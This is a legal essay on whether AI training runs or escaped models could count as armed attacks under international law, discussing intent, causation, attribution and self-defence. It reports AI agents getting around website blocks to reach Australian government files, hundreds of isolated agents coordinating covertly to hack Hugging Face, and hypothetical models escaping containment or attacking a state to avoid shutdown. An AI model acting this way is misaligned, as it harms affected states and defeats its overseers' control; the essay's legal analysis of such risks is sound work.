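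The International Court of Justice went further in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq War. Iran and Iraq were both laying mines in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the United States attacked two Iranian platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors, and American forces attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States claimed self-defence both times. The Court rejected both claims, partly because the evidence did not prove that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine.

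The Court also thought that the incidents before the first American attack would not have amounted to an armed attack on the United States even if Iran had been responsible for all of them. Whoever fired the missile was allegedly more than 100 kilometres away, and could only have programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters, not that particular tanker. American forces had boarded an Iranian vessel that they said was laying mines, but the Court saw no evidence that Iran, then at war with Iraq, had aimed the mines "specifically at the United States". Nor had the United States established that anyone laid the mine that damaged the *Bridgeton*, an American-flagged ship, with "the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

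On its face, this passage requires hostile intent, and the comment about the missile comes close to requiring specific intent. Mines in a shipping lane endanger every ship that passes, yet the Court asked whom Iran had meant them for. If the same reasoning applied to AI, damage to networks everywhere by an escaped model would not count as an armed attack on any particular country.

But the passage may not establish a general rule. The Court also thought that the incidents, even taken together, were not among the "most grave" uses of force, so it did not rely on intent alone. In the case of the *Samuel B. Roberts*, it accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence. The United States had alleged that Iran intended its mines to damage or sink American ships, but the Court focused here on who had laid the mine and did not ask whom it was meant for. *The Oil Platforms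 Case*, a critical study of the judgment, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. The Court's treatment of intent is an example, since it never said whether intent is part of the definition of an armed attack or only one way to identify the victim.

### Damage that nobody intended

The Tallinn Manual addresses the issue more directly, with an example in which a state spies on another's computers and unexpectedly causes significant damage to them. Most of the manual's experts held that intention is irrelevant and that only the scale and effects determine whether this is an armed attack. Others would not call it one, but accepted that the victim could take measures to counter the damage.

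This division arose among the experts behind the first edition. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* kept their rules and commentary, with modifications, as the views of that group, and states that it does not represent the position of any state. The majority view is therefore a respectable reading of the law, but it does not prove that governments have accepted that reading. Johnston agrees with the majority that intention is irrelevant.

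In *You can't cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, Kliem rejects judging cyber operations by their effects as inconsistent and dangerous, partly because it disregards an existing consensus on economic sanctions and on damage caused by espionage. The Tallinn example is a case of such damage. A supporter of the majority could answer that conventional spies seldom cause destruction comparable to a bombing, whereas a faulty program might. But Kliem's objection shows that grave consequences are not always enough to make an act a use of force, since even ruinous sanctions do not count as one.

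The Tallinn majority also said that any forcible response would have to be necessary, and expected this to be a significant hurdle when the damage was unintended. A state that learns its spying program is wrecking a neighbour's networks will usually want to switch it off, so contacting that state may work better than using force.

In the spill-over case, the victim would have its strongest claim if the model were still disabling air traffic control and the host state refused to shut down the data centre. But the damage would then no longer be purely accidental, because the host would be knowingly allowing it to continue.

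### Intent as evidence of a coming attack

All these disagreements are about harm that has already happened. After airliners have crashed, the Tallinn majority's view would let investigators classify the event by its effects, without knowing what anyone intended. A training run has usually done no harm yet, so a government that wants to use force at that stage must predict an attack. The other state's intent is often the main evidence for that prediction, even if intent is not part of the definition of an armed attack.

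Suppose a state's neighbour fuels its bombers. The neighbour may be preparing for an exercise or a raid, and the bombers look the same either way. The state could tell which it is from an intercepted order that names a target. If the bombers then hit the target, the wreckage would be enough evidence of an attack, and the order would matter mainly for assigning blame.

*Oil Platforms* suggests how demanding a court might be about such evidence. About three months before the missile hit the tanker, Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, had announced that Iran would attack the United States if it did not "leave the region". The Court held that this was evidently not enough to prove that Iran was behind a later attack. Mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The United States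 bore the burden of proof because it was claiming self-defence. Both disputes were about past events, with damaged ships and eyewitnesses. A state that strikes first has to prove something that has not yet happened, so a hostile speech is unlikely to be enough.

Sincere fear would not be enough either. The United States argued that it had believed in good faith that attacking the platforms was necessary, and that the Court should allow it some discretion. The Court answered that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective". It added that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms, which did not suggest that it saw attacking them as necessary. A government that bombed a data centre without first raising its concerns with the host state would be open to the same criticism.

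The Tallinn experts were slightly more permissive toward defenders. They agreed that the lawfulness of a response depends on whether the victim reasonably judged that an armed attack was under way. This might protect a government that misread the evidence, but the government would still need evidence of an attack, not just of a dangerous model.

### Declared aims and accidental dangers

In the dominance case, the state's announcement is good evidence of hostile intent if it clearly means that the state will use force against particular rivals. If the state later used the model to crash a rival's military aircraft, the rival could easily show that the attack was deliberate.

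During training, the announcement is evidence of purpose, but the rival must still show that the model will work and that the leaders will order its use. The Court gave little weight to Khamenei's warning, which was more specific than a general boast about dominance. A list of targets, or an order to deploy the model on the day it is finished, would be much more persuasive.

A hostile state can also have an accident. Its half-trained model might escape and wreck a rival's radar network months before the leaders planned to use the model. The leaders wanted to use force against that rival but did not order this operation. On the view that Article 2(4) requires hostile intent, the closest comparison is a missile that launches at its intended enemy because of a technical fault. After hearing the leaders' speeches, the rival would have little reason to believe that the damage was accidental. Under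 the Tallinn experts' test, it might reasonably judge that the planned attack had begun.

In the accident case, no one has hostile intent, but that may not matter if the company's model has already killed people abroad. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would judge the incident by its scale and effects. The victim state would still have to show that a state was responsible and that force was necessary.

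Dropping the requirement of intent does little to help frightened governments before any harm occurs, because they have no effects to measure and, without a hostile plan, lack the usual evidence that any are coming. They might find other evidence. Suppose that the model keeps trying to break out during tests, and that its records contain a workable plan for disabling foreign power grids. These are the model's aims and not a state's, so they are not hostile intent in the legal sense. They could still show that harm was coming, as cracks in a dam can warn of a flood. Such records could in principle replace evidence of a hostile plan, but only if an armed attack does not require hostile intent, because otherwise even a certain disaster would not be an attack.

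If the government read the records and let the training continue, knowing that grave harm abroad was virtually certain, it might itself have hostile intent in the wider sense that Buchan describes, even though it wanted only a better model. Most warnings about AI are less definite. An estimate that a model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping may be an excellent reason to stop training it, but it means the model will probably not escape, and it is not evidence that anyone intends an attack.

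## Can there be an armed attack with no chosen victim?

In the accident case, an escaped model might disable power grids, hospitals and armies worldwide, including those of the country that built it. Lawyers would struggle to identify the attack's intended target. They would also have to explain how the decision to start a training run caused harm that resulted from the model's own choices months later.

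### Targets and victims

A target is a state that someone has chosen to attack, and a victim is a state that suffers the attack. The Charter requires only a victim. Article 51 applies if an armed attack occurs "against a Member", and Article 2(4) protects "any state". If a government's agents released a lethal virus in a busy airport without caring which passengers caught it, every country that lost large numbers of people would have a good claim that it had suffered an armed attack, even though the agents had not chosen any of those countries.

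*Oil Platforms* supports the view that an armed attack needs a chosen victim, because the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had aimed its mines specifically at the United States. But Iran was at war with Iraq, so American ships could have been bystanders. The court's question makes less sense when there is no other enemy the weapon might have been meant for.

The agents in the airport chose to kill people, even if they did not choose which ones. In the accident case, the developer has not chosen to harm anyone, so the main obstacle to calling the accident an armed attack is that no one decided to use force. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts looked only at scale and effects, so for them neither the lack of a decision nor the lack of a target should matter.

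The model might pick a target itself. For example, it might attack one country's power grid because that country was about to shut the model down. That still would not mean a state had chosen the victim, because the model's aims are not a state's.

Harm to the developer's own country does not rule out an attack, since an army whose poison gas blows back over its own trenches has still attacked the enemy. But such harm does suggest that nobody planned it. It also makes force harder to justify as necessary, because a government whose own cities are in danger has a strong reason to stop the model once it believes the warnings. Other states should therefore show that government their evidence before they consider bombing.

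States have not treated past accidents of this kind as attacks. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe, no government claimed a right of self-defence against the Soviet Union.

### A danger to every state

If one operation gravely harms ten states, each is a victim and may defend itself. The threshold is the same however many states are in danger. Each must show an armed attack against itself, or on many readings an imminent one. A state that cannot show this may act in a victim's defence only if the victim requests help.

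Harm spread thinly across many countries is a further problem. Suppose an escaped model causes accidents that kill 1,900 people, ten in each of 190 countries. If all of them had died in one country, the harm would easily be grave enough for an armed attack. But each country has lost only about as many people as Eritrea said it lost in the first clashes near Badme, which were not an armed attack. The Court has been willing to consider several incidents against the same state together, but it has not added up the losses of different states.

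The ban on force is an obligation *erga omnes*, one that each state owes to all the others. Buchan argues that the whole international community therefore has an interest in treating unintended force as a breach. Any state could then object to the breach and demand that it stop, even if the harm fell elsewhere. This does not entitle every state to use force. If it did, any government could join any war on the victim's side uninvited.

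Giving every state its own right to strike at a shared danger also has a practical problem. The UN has 193 members, and a data centre would be bombed if just one capable government became convinced that the model inside was about to escape. That government might be the one with the least reliable intelligence. The Security Council's procedure has faults, but it requires a frightened government to persuade others before it strikes.

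### The "but for" test

Once harm has occurred, the victim must show that a state caused it. Causation is separate from attribution, which is the question of whether an act counts as the state's own. We assume here that a government laboratory is training the model, so attribution is not at issue.

Article 2(4) does not mention causation, but Buchan infers that it is required because a breach depends on effects, and from governments' recent statements on cyber operations. The usual example is a state that locks a hospital's computers to extort money. If patients die because doctors cannot use the system, lawyers have to decide whether the state caused those deaths or only committed extortion.

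International courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In one of Buchan's examples, a surveillance drone crashes in bad weather and hurts people in the country below. The state that launched the drone is a cause of the harm, because without the launch there would have been no crash. If a hostile outsider uses deception to make an armed drone hit the wrong target, both the outsider and the state that sent the drone are causes of the harm.

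An escaped model passes this test easily, because it would not exist without the training run. But it also would not exist without the chips and the electricity, so the test does little to narrow down who is responsible.

The "but for" test can also fail to identify any cause. Buchan imagines several states that separately launch cyber operations against the same military communications system, each powerful enough to disable it. The system would have failed even if any one state had not acted, so none of them counts as a cause. The same would be true of two laboratories if their models escaped on the same night and each did enough to shut down the same power grid. Some scholars would instead count conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. Both laboratories would then count as causes, but Buchan finds little sign that international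 courts have adopted this test.

A developer's argument that a rival would otherwise have trained an equally dangerous model is not a good answer to the "but for" test, because a rival's model finished a year later would not have shut down the same grid on the same night.

### Direct, proximate or foreseeable harm

The second stage, legal causation, limits a state's responsibility to the effects for which it is fair to blame that state. Governments favour different standards of legal causation and have stated them mainly for cyber operations.

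Norway looks at directness, or how clearly the operation is linked to the harm. The International Court of Justice used a similar standard in 2007, when it considered what Serbia owed Bosnia and Herzegovina for failing to prevent genocide. This test is easy to apply when harm follows in one step, but it leaves out indirect effects, which are common with software.

The United States asks whether an operation "proximately" results in the harm. This test allows a somewhat longer chain of events, but nobody has said how long, and Buchan considers it too vague to be much use.

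Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to expected effects in their statements, and Buchan reads these references as a test of reasonable foreseeability. Under that test, a state is responsible if a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen the harm, even if its own officials did not. Taking every reasonable precaution is not a defence if the harm was still foreseeable.

Other states have not clearly chosen a standard. Austria says the activity must lead to the harm, while Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic say the harm must result from the operation.

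Buchan's examples all involve systems a state has deployed. The table extends the three standards to a model that escapes from a government laboratory during training and shuts down a foreign power grid, killing people.

| Standard | Support | Did the laboratory cause the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Norway | Probably not, if each of the model's own decisions counts as a separate step |
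| Proximity | United States | Unclear, because nobody has said how many steps are too many |
| Reasonable foreseeability | Australia, New Zealand, African Union | Yes, if a reasonable state would have expected an escape of this kind |

Whether the harm is direct depends on how one views the model. A guided missile makes many small corrections on its way to a target, but the explosion is still a direct result of the launch because the missile is carrying out its operator's choice of target. A model that escapes a laboratory on its own and then decides to attack a power grid is doing something its developer never chose, so its decisions look more like those of an outsider who intervenes.

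Buchan considers a similar case, in which a state programs software to copy data secretly from a foreign network, but the software deletes the data or shuts the network down on its own because that seems to serve its objective. Buchan thinks that states should not deploy such systems unless they are reasonably confident how the systems will behave, and that a state which goes ahead without that confidence should be responsible for any force that results, even though one could call the result an unforeseen event that breaks the chain of causation. On this view, the less a state's engineers understand a model, the harder it is for them to claim that they could not have expected trouble.

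Some writers object that almost anything is foreseeable, so the standard could make liability unlimited. Buchan replies that the standard limits liability because it is objective. That is convincing for drones, since a reasonable state can check the weather forecast, but less so for the most advanced AI models, because nobody can yet predict their behaviour well. If that uncertainty is enough to make harm foreseeable, a state that trains such a model could be responsible for nearly anything it does. This may still be a sensible rule for assigning compensation, but it is a poor justification for bombing a state.

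### Warnings from developers

On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). After warnings like these, a government that lost control of a dangerous model could hardly say that nobody had imagined it. But while some experts think such a catastrophe is the probable result of building superintelligence with present methods, others think it is far-fetched.

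Whether the warnings make a catastrophe legally foreseeable depends on how likely the harm has to be, and Buchan words this requirement in two ways. The general test requires that a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm *would* occur in the ordinary course of events, which a 5 per cent risk does not satisfy. But for AI systems that turn to force on their own, Buchan requires only that a reasonable state would have foreseen "the potential for force to be used", and a 5 per cent risk clearly meets that standard.

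One compromise would be to require a lower likelihood of harm when the possible harm is greater, as many national courts do in negligence cases. People might ignore a 5 per cent chance of a broken window, but few would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. However, no government seems to have proposed this approach for the ban on force.

The content of a warning also matters. An engineer's report that a particular model has twice left its test environment is much better evidence of what that model will do next month than a statement that AI might one day destroy civilisation. Buchan similarly argues that if a drone has crashed because someone jammed its signals, it is foreseeable that a similar drone will crash the same way. Marques would apply this to well-documented weaknesses in AI systems, so that only unusually sophisticated or unprecedented interference might relieve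 the state of responsibility.

Some people suspect that developers exaggerate the danger for commercial reasons. Cory Alpert, a former White House official, acknowledges in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that Anthropic's warnings may have been "a market play" before its expected sale of shares. If so, the warnings are weaker evidence that the danger is real, but they still show that the company had thought about the danger.

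Treating warnings as evidence could discourage developers from giving them. The objective standard reduces this problem because it depends on what a reasonable state would have known, so a developer would gain little by keeping quiet about a well-known risk.

Foreseeable harm does not make training an armed attack before anything has happened. Buchan notes that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* counts all the reasonably foreseeable effects of a cyber operation when judging whether it is an armed attack. If saboteurs have just tampered with a city's water treatment, the city's government can count the expected poisonings before anyone falls ill. But in that example the saboteurs have already carried out an operation against the city, whereas a training run is not an operation against anyone. If foreseeable harm were enough by itself, every dangerous chemical plant near a border would count as an armed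 attack.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

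The incident involved two American companies, so the law on force between states did not apply. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but decided not to sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

If the agents had instead broken into a foreign government's computers without causing injuries or serious damage, the break-in would still have been far below the threshold of an armed attack, and probably not a use of force at all. In Buchan's view, even placing software capable of an attack in another state's network is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, though it may be an unlawful threat. The number of agents and the length of the operation would make the break-in more alarming, but would not count as harm.

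Something close to this had already happened on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told ABC News that its models had been trying to answer questions about Australia in an internal evaluation. The site blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. It saw aggregate health statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", so this is a real spill-over case, and a state was among the victims.

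The agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable". He directed his response at OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*) and treated the incident as a matter for investigators and regulators, not for the armed forces.

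Australia might still have had a complaint under international law if a state had been responsible. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), van Benthem considers whether AI systems might breach another state's sovereignty without anyone intending it. According to the Tallinn Manual, a state violates another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with its inherently governmental functions. Lawyers still debate whether respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. Even if it is, a breach does not give the victim a right to use force.

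The legal answer would depend on the effects. If the agent had erased the statistics and officials had restored them from a backup the next day, the harm would still have been minor. If it had corrupted hospital records across the country for a week, some states would call that a use of force even without physical damage. If many patients had died because hospitals lost their records or life-support machines failed, the scale and effects could have amounted to an armed attack. The African Union's list of relevant factors includes how long an attack lasts, what and where the targets are, and how much damage it does.

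A government would then have to show that the deaths were a foreseeable result of the test. That would be easier now than in June 2026, because developers now know that a model can respond to an obstacle by breaking into a foreign government's computers. The June breach began with a request for information, much like Buchan's imagined software that was told only to copy data. Buchan thought that technology was not yet advanced enough for such software to use force on its own, and no agent has yet done so. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, according to Smalley and Greig. A developer that allows such access without strong safeguards would find it difficult to claim that it was surprised by the result.

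Even if hundreds of patients had died, Australia would have had little left to defend against by the time it learned the cause. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified Australian officials on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach occurred. Bombing a data centre then would have been punishment, unless the model was still causing harm or about to cause more.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

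Alpert points out that if a Russian or Chinese system had entered the Medicare site, Australia would have assumed that a hostile government had ordered the intrusion. In a crisis, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to respond.

The law on honest mistakes in self-defence is unsettled. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that uses force in response to an attack that never happened acts unlawfully, however careful it was. But after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might excuse a state, and several other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrow excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes made when a state has to react on the spot.

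The same standard could apply if an AI system makes the mistake. Suppose that a state guards its coast with armed underwater drones, and they sink two foreign warships that were passing peacefully. To show that its conduct was objectively reasonable, the state would have to prove that it had trained the drones on enough good data, tested them in realistic conditions and protected them from tampering. A reasonable state would also withdraw them after the first error. The state could not easily excuse the malfunction as an event beyond its control, because that excuse is not available to a state that accepted the risk.

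The excuse covers states that believed they were defending themselves, so it does not fit a laboratory that loses control of a model in training. Under Buchan's test, taking precautions would not excuse the laboratory either if the harm was still foreseeable. The excuse is more useful to a state that strikes a data centre because it mistakes an accident for an attack, but that state would have to show that its belief was reasonable given the information it had at the time.

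A false report from an AI system would rarely be enough to make a mistaken attack reasonable. According to the Lowy Institute, American forces were preparing in September 2026 to intercept a ship in the Middle East that they believed was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components, until officials found that a chatbot had invented the intelligence. If the forces had attacked the ship without anyone checking the source, their mistake would have been honest but hardly reasonable.

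A victim state that asks the host state before striking may still not learn whether the damage is deliberate, because the host may not know that one of its developers has lost control of a model. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia what it had found, and sent the news to a generic government inbox. The longer a developer stays silent while its model causes damage abroad, the more reasonable it is for the victim to believe the damage is deliberate.

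## If a company trains the model, whose attack would it be?

Companies train most of the leading AI models, but Article 2(4) binds only states. If a company's model crippled hospitals in another country, that country could accuse the company's home state of using force only if the law attributed the company's conduct to that state. Otherwise, the victim country would have to argue that a private company, or even the model itself, can commit an armed attack.

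### When private conduct becomes a state's

The International Law Commission set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 Articles on state responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but Albader notes in an essay on autonomous weapons that the International Court of Justice regards at least Articles 4 and 8 as customary law. According to the Commission's commentary, a state is not responsible for the conduct of people whom none of the rules covers, unless it has specifically agreed to be.

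Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its organs do, including its ministries, armed forces, courts and local councils. This applies however junior the officials are, and even if their work is commercial. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even if officials disobey instructions, so it would be responsible if a defence ministry researcher, in the course of official work, connected a model to the internet against orders.

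Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary's example is a railway company with police powers. The company's use of those powers counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. The category is narrow, and a law that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation is not enough.

Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the law. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras and helped them select targets. The Court held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' abuses, because nobody had proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which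 the abuses occurred.

In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia criticised this test as too strict. The tribunal required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state paid for and equipped the group and also helped to plan and supervise its military operations. Bosnia urged the International Court to adopt the looser test in its genocide case against Serbia, but the Court refused in 2007. It found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica and to punish those who carried it out, but not for the massacre itself. According to Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*, no claimant has ever met the effective control test before the Court.

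Article 11 applies when a state adopts private conduct as its own after the fact. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Court did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to prolong it. If a company's escaped model disabled a rival state's air defences and the company's government chose to keep the model running in those systems, the continuing operation could become the government's own act. A minister's remark that the rival deserved it would probably not be enough.

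### Contractors, ministries and state-owned companies

None of these rules covers a private laboratory that trains a model for profit, because it exercises no public authority and no official tells it what to do. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site in June 2026, the company was running an internal evaluation for its own purposes, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States. For the same reason, the accident case fails as a claim against the company's home state, however much damage the model does.

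Defence contracts bring a laboratory closer to the state but do not make it part of the state. Under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, American security agencies are to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are also to help companies secure their data centres, which could include joint testing and research. An attack by the armed forces using a purchased model would plainly be the state's act. But buying a model does not make its training the state's conduct, just as paying the contras did not make their raids American operations.

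If a defence ministry pays a laboratory to train a model to disable a named rival's radar, and specifies the training exercises, the laboratory is acting on the state's instructions. The training is then the state's conduct, although it is still preparation and not yet an attack. If the model escapes during an exercise and disables the real radar, that damage is harder to attribute to the state. Under the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that its contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". Disabling the radar looks incidental to this contract, but it would clearly go beyond a contract for a model to manage the ministry's payroll.

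A project run by the ministry itself is the simplest case, because Article 4 covers everything its staff do in their official capacity. If Albader is right about autonomous weapons, the state could not avoid responsibility by blaming outsiders either, because a state that deploys such a weapon knows that someone may hack it and remains responsible if someone does. A model still in training is not deployed, but a ministry that connected it to outside networks would be taking much the same risk.

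The commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. When an Iranian state oil company seized property, a claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. A rival that complained about a state-owned laboratory would therefore need evidence, beyond state ownership, that officials had decided what the laboratory should train or had ordered it to act abroad.

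### Does the power to stop a model amount to control?

The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to their major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expanded this oversight. Under the order, developers may volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days of government examination before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order sets up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities. It does not authorise compulsory licensing, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this limit covers developing models as well as releasing them.

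On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use, but in effect it ended all public access to the models until 1 July. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes that the government's review is voluntary "in name only", because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse.

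If that is right, the government has considerable control over who may use a finished model. A foreign state might argue that this control makes training by American companies attributable to the United States. The argument has some force, since a company will hesitate to spend heavily on a model that it may not be allowed to sell.

But Article 8 requires control over the conduct that broke the law. The government reviews a model's release, which comes after most of the training. As far as the public record shows, no official chose the data or the goals for Mythos. The government has even less control in the spill-over case, because the model causes damage before its developer has offered it for review.

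Being able to stop an activity is also different from directing it. The United States could have cut off the contras' money and weapons, but the Court still asked whether it had "actually exercised" enough control over the contras to treat them as acting on its behalf. Every government can close a factory or a laboratory. If that power counted as control, nearly all private conduct would be attributable to some state, and the rules of attribution would have no purpose. The government's approval of GPT-5.6 does not change this, because permission to release a model is not an instruction to attack anyone with it.

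But if a company wanted to halt a run because its model kept breaking out, and the government used the same power to order it to continue, the continued training would be on the state's instructions. The government's own tests are also its conduct. If the National Security Agency, which leads the classified measurements, tried a model on a foreign power grid and caused a blackout, the United States would be responsible under Article 4, no matter who had trained the model.

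Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Attribution would also have to be case by case, based on what officials did about a particular model. A foreign government would find that hard to establish. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework for reviewing models was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secrecy may make a rival suspect that the state is directing the training, but an arbitral decision that the commentary quotes requires "reasonable certainty" about who acted and how they were connected to the state.

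A government's power to stop a dangerous project matters more for due diligence, because a state that could have prevented harm abroad may have breached its own duty by doing nothing. It would then be responsible for failing to act, as Serbia was, but not for an armed attack.

### Can a private group commit an armed attack?

If no state is responsible for an attack, the victim might still claim self-defence against the private group that carried it out. Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be. The day after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368 without naming any state as the attacker. The United States soon went to war in Afghanistan with wide support.

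The International Court took a narrower view in its *Wall* opinion of 2004. Israel had defended the barrier it was building in the West Bank as protection against terrorist attacks. The Court answered that Article 51 recognises self-defence when one state attacks another, and that Israel did not claim a foreign state was responsible. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled, unlike the situation the Security Council had addressed in 2001. This second reason does not apply when a group attacks from abroad, so the opinion is weaker authority against self-defence in that case. Judge Higgins objected that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits it to attacks by states.

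A year later, in *Congo v. Uganda*, the Court considered Uganda's claim that it had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo to defend itself against cross-border attacks by rebels based there. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the attacks, directly or indirectly, and rejected the claim. But it expressly declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces can ever justify self-defence. Judges Kooijmans and Simma thought they could. The Court also observed that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border hardly seemed proportionate to the rebels' attacks.

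### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

States that accept self-defence against private groups have to explain why they may use force on the territory of a state that did not attack them. They usually answer that the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) recounts the doctrine's history. In 1837, British forces entered the United States to attack Canadian rebels and their American supporters, and Britain later argued that American efforts to restrain them had been "wholly ineffectual". The legal scholar Ashley Deeks traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a state at war may act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state does not stop them.

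The campaign against Islamic State in Syria, which began in 2014, led many governments to state their positions on the doctrine. The United States said that Syria could not and would not confront the group's safe havens. A survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko, which Terranova uses, found that ten states had explicitly endorsed the doctrine at some point and three had done so implicitly. Belgium, for example, relied on Syria's loss of effective control over part of its territory. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. Russia had used the doctrine's language in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted on either the host state's consent or the Security Council's approval. Thirteen supporters, one of which has changed its position, are not enough to establish a rule for 193 UN members, although they include several of the states most likely to use force.

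Terranova expects armed groups to adopt AI weapons and worries that the doctrine would then expose poor countries to repeated intervention, because they could rarely stop such attacks. In one example, terrorists in a very poor country launch a swarm of partly autonomous drones at crowds in a richer one. Under the present doctrine, the victim could decide for itself that the host was unable to respond, and then attack the group there. Terranova would drop the word "unable". The victim would then have to offer help first, and could act alone only if the host refused the help needed to meet the danger.

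This would be an improvement, but Terranova would still let the victim go further without the host's approval if the victim concluded that the agreed help was insufficient. A host that cooperated fully could therefore still be attacked, in effect, for being unable to deal with the danger.

Terranova also suggests that a victim should show that it can deal with the threat better than the host can. That condition would be useful if a model had escaped and copied itself elsewhere, because the host may be better able than a foreign air force to trace the copies.

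The doctrine offers little help to a state that fears a company's training run. It concerns where a victim may respond to an armed attack, and does not turn the group's conduct into one. The groups in Terranova's examples had fighters and enemies, whereas the company in the accident case is a business that does not want to harm anyone. The host state would also seldom be unable to act, because the countries where companies train the most advanced models have police, courts and the power to cut off electricity. Those countries may well be unwilling to halt a training run, but their refusal would not make the training an armed attack.

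The answer could be different for a terrorist group that trained a model and used it to crash airliners. Under the view many states have taken since 2001, this could be an armed attack, and the victim state might lawfully destroy the group's computers if the host state would not. While the group was still training the model, the victim state would have to show at least that an attack was imminent.

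### Could the model be the attacker?

If an armed attack needs neither a state nor, as most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought, any intention to cause harm, one might ask why it needs human beings. An escaped model might choose a target, break into its networks and kill thousands of people, and to the victims this would look like an attack by the model.

Under present law, the model itself cannot be the attacker. A state can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) explains, so attribution starts from what people did. Article 8 likewise covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons", which does not include a model. International law gives a model no rights or duties, so it cannot breach the ban on force, and no court could order it to pay compensation. When a machine does harm, lawyers look for the people who built it, used it or failed to control it. Albader takes a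 similar approach to a malfunctioning autonomous weapon and holds the state that deployed it responsible.

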